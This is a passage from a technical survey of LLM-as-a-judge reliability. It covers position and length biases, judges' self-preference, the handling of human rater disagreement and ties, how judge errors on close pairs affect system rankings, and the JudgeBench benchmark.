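Averaging a judge's results over both orders can remove a slot bias because only the bias changes sign when the responses are swapped. If d is the quality gap and b is the slot bias, the log-odds are d + b in one order and d − b in the other, and their average is d. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single order can't separate the two terms. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) applies the same calculation to verdicts on a five-step scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favour the first slot. If the judge calls response A "slightly better" (+1) when it comes first and calls a tie (0) when it comes second, the judge's preference is half a step for A and half a step for the first slot.

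When a judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses, the usual rule is to call a tie, which throws information away. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) instead averaged the probabilities the judge assigned to each verdict across both orders, then chose a verdict. If a judge gives A 90% when A comes first and 40% when A comes second, the verdicts conflict, but the average of 65% still favours A. This method raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench, a set of pairs with a known preferred response, where a tie earns half a point. The whole gain came from pairs on which the two orders conflicted, because averaging makes no difference when they agree. Llama-3.1-8B is a small and heavily biased judge, and one whose verdicts conflict less often would have less to gain.

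A bias towards length or style favours the same response in either order, so swapping can't remove it. Suppose the longer response is worse by 0.2 and the judge adds 0.5 for length. Slot bias aside, the longer response then leads by 0.3 in both orders, so a judge with little noise will pick it twice and pass the consistency check.

Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each one with a reworded copy of its own list, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 both preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. Mikhailov and colleagues tested newer judges, using verdicts from both orders, and found that they chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, against 60.2% for human annotators. On overall quality, judges and humans hardly differed when the responses were of similar length, but judges favoured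 the longer one 9.1 percentage points more often than humans did when it was at least twice as long. Longer responses also differ in content, so length alone doesn't explain the excess. Most of the judges they checked also favoured responses from their own model family, typically by 5 to 11 points. Swapping the order of the responses doesn't remove either bias.

Slot and style can also interact, which the formula leaves out. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), the judges always called identical plain answers a tie, in either order. Order effects appeared once one of the answers had what looked like citations. Scoring responses one at a time doesn't entirely avoid order effects either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports them within the scoring rubric, and the response with the top score changed on 15% to 41% of prompts.

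Swapping the order of the responses can still help flag unreliable verdicts, even on hard pairs. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, where one response is correct and the other is wrong. When a judge's verdict changed with the order, its first verdict was right 47% to 51% of the time, about what guessing would give. When the verdict stayed the same, it was right only 60% to 69% of the time.

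## Responses on which human raters disagree

Swap tests can show that a judge is unstable, but not how much of the decline in agreement comes from the judge and how much from the human raters. To separate the two, researchers collect several human ratings per item, group the items by how well the raters agreed, and compare the judge with a person on each group. A fair comparison is difficult because the obvious methods favour the judge on items where the raters disagree.

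### Sorting items by human agreement

*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sorted several datasets this way. In one of them, MNLI, five people decided whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The AI judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers compared its most common answer with the human majority. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between the judge and their majority, so the judge seemed as good as a person.

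Sorting the items by how many of the five human raters agreed made the judge look worse than people on clear items and much better on disputed ones. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, their alpha was 1.00 by definition and the judge's was 0.83. On the 16% where at most three agreed, the people's alpha was 0.04 and the judge's was 0.37.

Elangovan and colleagues call the second result an illusion and show that a random labeller can produce it too. On items where two people gave opposite yes-or-no answers, they never agree with each other, but any third answer, even a coin toss, always matches one of them.

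They also looked at MT-Bench comparisons with at least three human ratings, for three pairs of models. When their figures for the three pairs are added together, GPT-4 matched the human majority on 40 of 51 comparisons where the raters were unanimous (78%) and on 39 of 59 where between 60% and 80% of them agreed (66%). The difference is in the expected direction, but 12 points is within sampling error for groups this small.

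### Scoring a person the way the judge is scored

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* sorts items the same way but uses a different human baseline. It covers three software-engineering benchmarks. Three people rated each of 1,163 code summaries, six people rated each of 400 commit messages (the notes programmers attach to a change), and nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. The table gives the alpha among the raters, followed by the share of items in brackets.

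| What people rated | All items | High consensus | Partial consensus | Low consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries: adequacy of content | 0.75 | 1.00 (42%) | 0.54 (50%) | 0.01 (8%) |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 1.00 (8.5%) | 0.76 (46.5%) | 0.24 (45%) |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.69 | 1.00 (21%) | 0.83 (29%) | 0.40 (50%) |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.35 (48%) | 0.12 (45%) | −0.02 (7%) |

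For summaries, high consensus means that all three people gave the same score, and low consensus means that all three scores differed. For commit messages, low consensus means that the six scores spanned at least two points on a five-point scale. Agreement has to fall from left to right because the raters' agreement defines the columns. The shares are more informative because they show that people disagreed substantially on half of the commit messages, even though the overall alpha was a respectable 0.69.

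These figures come from ratings of single items, so they don't directly apply to comparisons between pairs. Two people who give a summary a 3 and a 4 may differ only in strictness, and could still agree about which of two summaries is better.

The original studies compared each judge with a pooled label, the median or mean of the human ratings, which gives it an advantage over individual people compared with each other. The matched baseline gives a person the same advantage. It holds out each rater in turn and compares that rater's scores with the median of the others. These are the results for commit messages:

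| Agreement with pooled ratings | All items | High consensus | Partial consensus | Low consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changed: held-out person | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| What changed: GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Why it changed: held-out person | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Why it changed: GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

GPT-4's agreement with human raters falls by 0.72 between high and low consensus, and the held-out person's falls by 0.66. Most of the decline would therefore have occurred with a person as the judge, although GPT-4 agrees with the raters less than the person does at every level of consensus.

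GPT-4 seems to outperform people on the disputed messages. Its agreement with the raters is 0.63, while their agreement with each other is 0.40. Against a rater held out from the pool, who reaches 0.57, GPT-4's lead falls from 0.24 to 0.06 and is not statistically significant. When GPT-4 is compared with one rater at a time instead of with pooled ratings, it has a small but significant lead of 0.07.

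### Putting a person in the judge's place

The matched baseline leaves another problem unsolved. An item counts as disputed because these particular raters gave it different scores, so choosing disputed items guarantees that the raters will agree poorly on them. The judge's score played no part in the choice, so the selection doesn't lower the judge's agreement with the raters in the same way.

On code summaries that all three people scored differently, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out person by 0.43 in both Java and Python, even with the matched baseline. When one human rating was treated as the judge's and only summaries on which the other two raters disagreed were kept, the human "judge" led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. GPT-4-turbo, scored on the same summaries against the same two raters, led by only 0.26 and 0.30. An ordinary rater would therefore also have shown this apparent superiority.

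Each commit message had six raters, so the researchers could use a cleaner method, with three raters sorting the messages and the other three supplying the baseline. With this method, GPT-4's lead on the disputed "why" messages was 0.03.

The same selection effect inflates human scores on the unanimous items, where a held-out person can't score below 1.00 because their own rating helped select those items. When only the other five raters' scores were used to select items, a held-out person scored 0.93 on "what changed" and 0.76 on "why". GPT-4 was still significantly worse on both. On readability, this change reduced Mistral Large's shortfall on high-consensus items from 0.27 to 0.13, and the shortfall was no longer significant.

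Across all items, the held-out person beat the judge in all nine comparisons (three criteria for summaries in each of two languages, two for commit messages, and readability). The margins ranged from 0.03 to 0.30, and the one for readability wasn't significant. The judges therefore do fall short, most clearly on items where people agree. The disputed items provide little evidence either way.

Newer models didn't consistently reduce the shortfall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 all did better than GPT-4 on what changed (0.54, 0.47 and 0.45, against 0.41) and worse on why (0.60, 0.64 and 0.60, against 0.75). None of them beat the older judges in more than four of the nine comparisons. The test somewhat favored the older judges, which were the best of several that the original studies had tried on the same data. The newer models also had to use those studies' prompts.

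The study also proposes a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, on which random scoring gets 0 and a typical human rater gets 1. The score weights each item by how much closer the raters are to each other than a random scorer would be to them. The disputed "why" messages make up half of the items but receive 17% of the weight. GPT-4 scores 0.87 on that criterion. This is a sensible way to rank judges, but it gives less weight to items on which people disagree, so a high score is weak evidence of how a judge handles near ties.

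### When more than one rating is defensible

A rater who has to choose one option may think that two are reasonable, but held-out baselines treat the chosen option as that person's view. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares such forced choices with "response sets", in which a rater marks every option that could reasonably apply.

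Suppose a person and an AI judge both think that either of two email subject lines would do. If they have to choose, the person always picks the shorter one and the judge always picks the longer one. Their agreement rate is zero, although they hold the same view. A person and a judge can also pick the same option while holding different views, for example when the person would accept only that option and the judge would accept either.

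Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices unless the instructions provide an option for every case. If 60% of raters answer "yes", for example, all of those raters may have ruled out "no", or half of them may have thought that either answer would do, and collecting more forced-choice ratings wouldn't show which is true.

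The top-ranked judge can change depending on whether judges are measured against forced choices or response sets. In a test on toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges on forced choices, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. On response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with the human decisions.

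However, the human response sets in these experiments were simulated, because the people had made only forced choices, while the judges answered in both formats. The researchers assumed various rates at which people who chose one option would also have accepted the other, and took the range of rates from the judges. The experiments show that rankings can reverse under plausible assumptions, but not how often they do in practice.

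Their simplest remedy is to add a clearly defined "maybe" option when raters score one response, or a tie option when they compare two. MT-Bench raters were instructed to use ties sparingly, so many of their votes on close pairs are probably forced choices in effect.

### Pairs that divide people

The best evidence on pairs comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It covers two collections of human preferences, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, with four raters per pair) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters per pair). Raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, after the researchers set aside pairs that drew only ties or slight preferences.

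They then read samples of these pairs to find out why raters disagreed. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Formatting and ambiguous requests were also common factors. Errors in a response were a factor in only 14% and 24%, respectively. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Raters could reasonably prefer either one, depending on how much detail they want.

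When raters disagree about which of two responses is better, each rater may still see a large difference between them, unlike in a near tie. In 11% of MultiPref pairs, some raters strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other. If the votes split evenly, a Bradley–Terry model gives the pair a quality gap of zero, the same as for two nearly identical responses.

AI judges treat these pairs much like clear ones. Zhang and colleagues ran a judge with the Arena-Hard prompt and counted how often it named a winner instead of calling a tie:

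| How the human raters voted | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed about the winner | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge partly detected when people saw no difference between responses, but it was as decisive on the strongly divisive pairs as on the agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues think it should call a tie when people are likely to disagree. Whether it should depends on how the verdict will be used. If three of four raters prefer one response, a developer who wants to please the majority needs the judge to pick that response. But the developer then can't tell from the verdict that a quarter of the raters disagreed.

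The judge also consistently favors certain kinds of responses when raters disagree. On disputed pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. If developers train a model on such choices, it will learn to favor one side of a question on which people disagree.

Reward models have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's five-point ratings. Its rewards for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they strongly disagreed, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. They also tested whether a small difference in reward could identify the divisive pairs, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. A model that predicted both an average reward and a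 spread of rewards for each response scored 0.62 on MultiPref. This suggests that the text of the responses contains some information about whether people will disagree, which ordinary reward models don't use.

A strong judge can still agree with individual people more than those people agree with each other. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaced one rating in panels of three human ratings with a model's and measured how the panel's agreement changed. On MultiPref, the human panels had an alpha of 0.28. Alpha rose to 0.33 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a person and fell to 0.24 when either of two GPT-5.6 models did. Two of the three pairings in a mixed panel involve the model, so Gemini's alpha with a single person must be roughly 0.36, and GPT-5.6's roughly 0.22.

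Gemini's lead is better evidence than the earlier leads because the comparison doesn't use a pooled label or select disputed items. But the comparison includes both close and clear pairs, so the lead could come entirely from the clear ones.

### Requirements for a fair test on near ties

A fair test needs several raters per pair, preferably six. Three can sort the pairs by closeness while the other three provide the human baseline, which prevents the selection effect. With only three raters, holding one out leaves two, and pooling two ratings removes little noise. The same people don't have to rate every pair. The test by Calderon and colleagues needs each person to rate a good number of items, but Omar and colleagues' version works even if everyone rates only a few.

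Raters also need a tie option, with instructions on when to use it. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people compare 120 pairs of answers, and excluded the rater who agreed least with the rest. Among the remaining five, 63% of disagreements were between one rater who called a tie and another who picked a winner. When two raters both picked a winner, their average kappa was 0.68. Excluding the sixth rater makes people look somewhat more consistent than they are, but raters clearly had the most trouble deciding whether there was a difference worth reporting. In Chatbot Arena data, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models, and 21.1% across closely matched pairs. Without a tie option, many of these votes would be arbitrary choices.

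A tie option can't replace the extra raters. On the necklace question, each rater might confidently choose a winner, so only a second or third rating would reveal the disagreement.

The held-out person must judge the same pairs with the same options as the judge, and be compared with the same pooled ratings. Even then, the result means little if people hardly agree with each other. Omar and colleagues allow the judge a margin that grows with human disagreement, and in their simulations a judge answering at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two raters reach a kappa of 0.2 at a quality gap of about 1, so pairs with a smaller gap fall below the threshold.

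Those pairs require a large sample because the signal is weak. At a gap of 0.4, the agreement rates of a typical person and a perfect judge differ by only about eight points. Reducing the margin of error on either rate to four points takes about 600 pairs, with one comparison on each.

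## Whether errors on close pairs spoil a ranking of systems

A judge used to rank systems can get some verdicts wrong, as long as the order is right after thousands of them. Brocai and Becker argue that a judge can be unreliable on close pairs and still produce a good ranking, so the usual tests make some capable judges look bad. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five current judges rank nine chatbots. Two of the rankings came close to the human one, and one had very little in common with it. The two papers mostly concern different kinds of error, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

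### Why errors on close pairs should cost little

Brocai and Becker criticise three common tests of a judge. The first checks whether its verdicts stay the same when the two responses swap positions. The second checks whether its verdicts are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The third measures how often the judge agrees with a human about individual pairs. All three tests count every pair equally, and most of the failures occur on close pairs.

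Under the Bradley–Terry model, upsets are expected on close pairs, so they are much weaker evidence against a judge than upsets at large gaps. A test that counts both equally therefore gives most of its weight to the least informative comparisons.

That argument concerns how much an error reveals about the judge, not how much it damages the ranking. In one respect, all errors do equal damage. If every item is compared with every other item equally often, a Bradley–Terry ranking orders the items by their number of wins, and a wrong verdict moves one win from the better item to the worse one, whether the gap between them is large or small.

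Errors on close pairs add up differently from errors on distant pairs. The text in the middle of a ranking of 200 has close rivals on both sides, so random errors give it some undeserved wins over slightly better texts and some undeserved losses to slightly worse ones, and these roughly cancel. The best text's distant rivals are all worse, so every error against them is an undeserved loss. At the bottom of the ranking, every such error is an undeserved win. Errors on distant pairs therefore bring the scores closer together, so the remaining noise puts more texts in the wrong order.

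Brocai and Becker tested this in a simulation. They gave items normally distributed strengths and drew human verdicts from the Bradley–Terry model. They then created judges that all matched the human verdict on exactly 60% of comparisons and differed only in which comparisons they disagreed on. Some judges spread their disagreements evenly, and others concentrated them on pairs with large gaps in strength. The more a judge's disagreements were concentrated on pairs with large gaps, the less its ranking resembled the true one.

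The size of the effect depends on the assumptions. It shrinks as agreement rises above 60%, because every judge then gets closer to the correct ranking. It also shrinks if judges choose at random on close pairs instead of contradicting the human. A random choice still agrees with the human half the time, so fewer of the judge's disagreements can fall on close pairs. The effect grows if the systems' strengths are spread uniformly, which leaves fewer close pairs.

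### Six small judges on school texts

To test real judges, Brocai and Becker needed texts whose quality gaps were known. They used 200 reading passages from CLEAR, a collection in which teachers had compared pairs of texts and picked the one that students would understand more easily. They also used 200 school essays from ASAP 2.0, which human graders had scored from 1 to 6. Six small models judged pairs from each collection in both orders. These are the results for the reading passages, with rank correlation (Spearman's, where 1 means an identical order) in the last column:

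| Judge | Same verdict in both orders, all pairs | Closest quarter of pairs | Most distant quarter | Rank correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |

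Gemma 3 12B had the second-worst consistency on close pairs but produced the best ranking. Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict on 78% of all pairs when the order was reversed, yet its ranking was about as good as that of GPT-5.4 nano, which changed its verdict on 22%. Judging each pair in both orders cancelled most of Gemma 3 4B's position bias, and the verdicts that stayed the same were enough to separate the easy texts from the difficult ones.

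Across both collections, consistency on the most distant pairs correlated with ranking quality at 0.90. The correlation was 0.56 for consistency on all pairs and 0.25 for the closest pairs, and neither was statistically significant. These correlations come from 12 data points, two per judge. They suggest that consistency on distant pairs is a much better guide to ranking quality than overall consistency. They don't show that overall consistency is uninformative, because a true correlation of 0.56 could easily miss significance in such a small sample.

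Intransitive verdicts were mostly near ties. Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, made up 0.0% of triples for every judge. The usual pattern was a tie between A and B, a tie between B and C, and a win for A over C. A sensible judge will do this whenever the first two differences are each too small to pick a winner but their sum is large enough. The pattern appeared in 27% of Gemma 3 4B's triples on the reading passages and in 4% to 10% of the other judges'.

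Brocai and Becker tested real judges only for position bias and intransitivity, so their claim that agreement with humans on individual pairs is a poor guide to ranking quality is based on the simulation. They also chose small models because larger ones scored near the maximum on these texts. Their advice to test judges by size of gap has a practical drawback, since a researcher needs a human ranking to know which pairs are distant.

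### Nine chatbots and 4,000 votes

Ranking chatbots is a harder test because the leading ones are close together. Han and Kim registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and had the judges compare responses from 4,000 battles on Chatbot Arena, the public voting website. In each battle, one visitor votes between two responses, and Han and Kim kept only battles in which the visitor picked a winner. The votes come from a release covering 17 April to 25 July 2025, described in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. The nine chatbots formed 33 pairs with about 120 battles each.

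The judges evaluated each battle in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. Han and Kim measured the match between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 minus twice the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so each pair in the wrong order lowers τ by 0.056. The last column covers the 23 pairs on which human votes gave one chatbot a statistically clear lead. It shows how many of these pairs also had a clear lead in the judge's verdicts, and how many of those leads went to the chatbot that humans preferred.

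| Judge | Kappa with votes | Kendall's τ with human ranking | Same verdict in both orders | Clear human leads: right, of those the judge called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 86% | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 83% | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 88% | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 89% | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 79% | 7 of 14 |

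The median kappa was 0.22 and the median τ was 0.67. Han and Kim had correctly predicted low agreement on individual battles, but they had wrongly predicted a τ above 0.8, based on the common view that rankings change little when the judge changes. They had also planned to use a sixth judge but dropped it for logistical reasons after seeing some of the results.

Kappa is low partly because the judges called a tie on 12% to 22% of battles. The voters in this sample never did, so each of those ties counts as a disagreement. Without those battles, the kappas imply agreement of about 70% for Flash-Lite and 54% for Luna, assuming that judges and voters favour each slot equally often. In the 2023 Arena data, GPT-4 and human voters agreed 87% of the time when both named a winner, but the chatbots of 2023 were much further apart. In the newer data, voters preferred one chatbot to the other by less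 than 60 to 40 on ten of the 33 pairs.

Two findings support Brocai and Becker. First, consistency under swapping was a poor guide to ranking quality, since Opus was the most consistent judge and Haiku the second least. Second, the best rankings, from Haiku and Flash-Lite, misordered only neighbouring systems. Each had a τ of 0.89, meaning two pairs were in the wrong order, and a Spearman correlation of 0.967. With nine systems, both figures are possible only if two separate pairs of adjacent systems are reversed.

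The other three judges made mistakes that close pairs can't explain. Human voters put one chatbot clearly ahead in 23 pairs. Luna found a clear lead in 14 of them, but in seven of those 14 it favoured the chatbot the voters had ranked lower. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so the result may reflect that setting more than the model. Opus and Sonnet reasoned briefly and still did worse than the two cheaper models, Haiku and Flash-Lite.

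Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness than casual voters do, but they didn't test this. The cheaper judges match visitors' votes better, but those votes record preferences, so the closer match doesn't mean the judges' verdicts are more accurate.

### More verdicts don't remove a bias

Luna's errors might still have been random, with too few battles to average them out. Han and Kim tested this by repeatedly drawing samples of 25, 50 or 100 battles for a pair of chatbots and counting how often the samples favoured the chatbot that human voters preferred. On 22 of the 23 pairs with a clear human lead, Haiku and Flash-Lite favoured that chatbot in at least 95% of samples of 25 verdicts. Human votes needed samples of at least 50 to reach 95% on eight of those pairs, so a verdict from one of these judges was less noisy than a human vote.

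Sonnet never reached 95% on six of the pairs, Opus on eight and Luna on 16. On those pairs, the judge's own win rate either favoured the wrong chatbot or was too close to 50% for samples of this size. In the first case, extra verdicts would only make the wrong answer more certain. (Han and Kim connect this with a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that limits how many human labels a judge can save.)

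How the judges treat different companies' chatbots helps explain the pattern. This table shows how many percentage points better or worse each company's chatbots did with each judge than with human voters. The columns follow the human ranking, in which Google's and OpenAI's chatbots took the top four places and Anthropic's took the last three.

| Judge | Google | OpenAI | Alibaba | Mistral | Anthropic |
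|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +15.5 | +12.5 | −6.2 | −10.5 | −11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −3.2 | −6.6 | −10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −16.9 | −15.4 | +7.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −19.0 | −15.9 | +10.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −11.4 | −7.4 | −14.5 | −12.5 | +24.5 |

Han and Kim read the table as evidence that Flash-Lite favours its own company's chatbots and that Haiku disfavours its own. But in both rows the numbers fall steadily from the company that voters ranked highest to the one they ranked lowest. A judge that shared the voters' standards but applied them more consistently would produce the same pattern, because it would pick the better chatbot more often than individual voters do, so these two rows may reflect little bias.

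Lower noise can't explain the other three rows, because they place the chatbots that voters ranked last higher than voters did. Opus and Sonnet ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh. Luna's preference for Anthropic's chatbots is the largest in the table and explains much of its poor ranking. Luna is an OpenAI model, so it isn't favoring its own family.

A second judge doesn't reliably expose such a bias. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions, but left a conclusion on only eight of the 23 pairs, and seven of those were right. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and were wrong on the same one. In both cases, someone without human votes would see two judges agreeing. A majority vote of all five judges gave a τ of 0.78, lower than Haiku's or Flash-Lite's.

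### When every judge opposes the voter

Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all named a winner in 2,351 battles, and all three disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of them. If the judges' disagreements with the vote had been independent of one another, the expected share would have been 3.5%, the product of their individual disagreement rates.

The excess looks like evidence of a shared bias, but each battle has a single vote, and a bad vote makes every good judge appear wrong at the same time. Two simple calculations, each with three equally good judges, show how little the 15.8% reveals:

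| Assumption | Expected if disagreements were independent | All three oppose the vote |
|---|---|---|
| No shared bias: voters pick the better response 75% of the time, and each judge does so 85% of the time | 3.4% | 15.6% |
| Shared bias: the vote is always right, one bias misleads all three judges on 15% of battles, and each errs separately on 21% of the rest | 3.5% | 15.8% |

The data fit almost exactly whether we assume that voters are noisy or that the vote is always right. When the judges unanimously oppose the voter, they are nearly always right under the first assumption and always wrong under the second. A second vote on the same battles would distinguish the two assumptions, because about three quarters of the second voters would side with the judges if voters are noisy, and none would if the vote is always right.

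The rate of unanimous opposition was lower for pairs of chatbots with a larger gap in human votes. Han and Kim take this as a sign of voter noise, since people make fewer arbitrary choices when one chatbot is clearly better. In the first calculation, raising voter accuracy from 75% to 90% cuts the rate from 15.6% to about 6%. But a shared bias would produce the same decline, because a fixed bias reverses fewer verdicts as the gap grows.

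Their other evidence is stronger. Averaging about 120 votes per pair removes most of the voter noise, and the three judges then shared only one wrong conclusion on the 23 pairs where voters clearly favored one system. A large bias common to all three should have caused more shared errors, but a smaller one could remain because it wouldn't reverse a clear lead. All five judges rated Alibaba's and Mistral's chatbots lower than voters did. Low noise explains this for Haiku and Flash-Lite but not for the other three.

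In September 2026, the company behind Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, published *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, a similar comparison with more judges but fewer battles. Its main finding is that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. Twelve models judged 1,460 English-language battles from 2026, and Han and Kim report that the judges agreed with one another far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve picked the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

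Unanimous verdicts should include the clearest battles, so 60.6% agreement with voters is low. If the judges were always right, voters would have picked the better response only about 61% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.43. Twelve models would then be reliably detecting a difference that people barely notice. That is possible if the models are much less noisy than people, but they may also all favour some feature that voters care less about. In some battles a judge had written one of the responses, but this can't account for most of the unanimous verdicts against the voter, because at most two of the twelve judges could have been favouring their own work.

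Some of the disagreement must come from a difference in taste. Arena trained a reward model on millions of its votes and reports that the model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than Gemini 3 and GPT-5 do as judges. No model can predict noise, so the votes contain a regular pattern that the judges miss. Arena also reports that judges do worst when the competing models are strong and neither response is clearly better in every respect. The pattern could reflect voters' good judgment or their fondness for certain styles, and the reward model's higher accuracy doesn't show which.

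### Comparing molecules against laboratory measurements

Laboratory measurements avoid noisy votes. Wijaya, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Discovery Under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 which of two molecules had the higher value of some property, such as solubility, and compared its answers with experimental data. The quality gap here is the difference between the two measured values, divided by the standard deviation of that property in the dataset.

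Claude was near chance on molecules with similar values, and its accuracy rose to about 65% at the largest gaps. Human disagreement can't explain the lower accuracy on close pairs, because no human rater was involved. Experimental error could affect the closest pairs. The other pairs had a correct answer that Claude often missed, so they were hard pairs rather than near ties.

The result also shows that judges can be unreliable even on distant pairs. On the school texts, most of the judges were nearly always consistent when the gap was large, but Claude's verdicts on molecules were wrong about a third of the time at large gaps. This may be partly because the procedure sends the judge pairs whose order is still uncertain after a comparison that uses fewer resources, and these are probably harder than random pairs with the same gap.

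Wijaya and colleagues used the comparisons to choose which molecules to test next, aiming to find the ten best in a collection in as few rounds of experiments as possible. In simulations, they replaced the judge with one whose errors they could control. The errors were either equally likely on every pair, more likely on pairs with similar values, or dependent on the molecules' core structure. The search worked best overall when errors were concentrated on pairs with similar values. This result supports Brocai and Becker on a different task and with a different measure of success.

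Claude was less useful than a simulated judge that was right 75% of the time. On a measure of how quickly it found the best molecules, the search scored 0.105 with Claude and 0.162 with the simulated judge. The search with Claude still slightly beat two older search methods that used the simulated judge (0.093 and 0.092). The test covered only three tasks with three runs each, but a judge near chance on close pairs evidently helped the search somewhat.

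### What happens when the systems are close

The two main studies are compatible if we distinguish random errors from biases. Suppose chatbot A deserves to win 75% of its battles against B. A judge that reverses the right verdict at random on 30% of battles will give A 60%, and one with a bias of six percentage points against A will give it 69%. Both still put A ahead. If A deserves only 55%, the judge with random errors gives it 52%, still ahead of B, but the biased judge gives it 49%, which puts B ahead.

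Random errors therefore raise the number of battles needed without changing the final order. Putting the better chatbot ahead with 95% probability takes about 270 battles if its win rate is 55% and about 1,700 if it is 52%. The biased judge would rank the 55% pair in the wrong order however many battles it judged.

In a Bradley–Terry model, a bias of size b in favour of a style adds b to the score of every system that writes in that style. Such a system can overtake rivals whose true lead is less than b, but not those further ahead. A ranking of 200 very different texts changes little, because each text moves past only its nearest neighbours. Swapping two neighbours lowers the Spearman correlation by less than 0.00001 in a list of 200 texts, but by 0.017 in a leaderboard of nine.

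The biases that Han and Kim measured are large by this standard. Opus gave Anthropic's chatbots about ten percentage points more than voters did. Near an even match, that corresponds to a b of about 0.4, which is enough to reverse a lead of nearly 60 to 40. Ten of the 33 pairs had a smaller lead than that. Luna's bias of 24.5 points corresponds to a b of about 1.1, enough to reverse a lead of nearly 75 to 25.

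Testing judges on pairs with a clear human lead, as Brocai and Becker recommend, would have identified Luna as a poor judge and favoured Haiku and Flash-Lite. It would be a weaker test of whether those two can order nearly equal chatbots, because a bias too small to affect the clear pairs could still decide the close ones. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more for leaderboards of closely matched systems. Checking a judge on such systems takes many human votes. At a win rate of 52%, people need about 1,700 battles, as many as an equally noisy judge with no bias would need.

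Ranking two nearly equal chatbots in the wrong order does little harm to someone who only wants to pick a good one. It matters more to a developer who compares each new version of a chatbot with the previous one and keeps the winner. The difference between versions may be small each time, and random errors will sometimes favor the better version and sometimes the worse. But a judge that gives higher ratings to longer answers will bias every comparison toward the version that writes more.

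## JudgeBench: one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model

Researchers can avoid noisy votes by using questions with known answers and pairing a correct response with an incorrect one. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) did this in *JudgeBench*, a set of 350 hard pairs. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, scored only a little above 50% on them.

### Correctness before style

Tan and colleagues argue that crowd workers can judge simple answers but can't reliably check a proof or a program in the time they have, so they tend to favour the longer or more plausible answer. This is believable, but the researchers didn't test human raters on JudgeBench's pairs.

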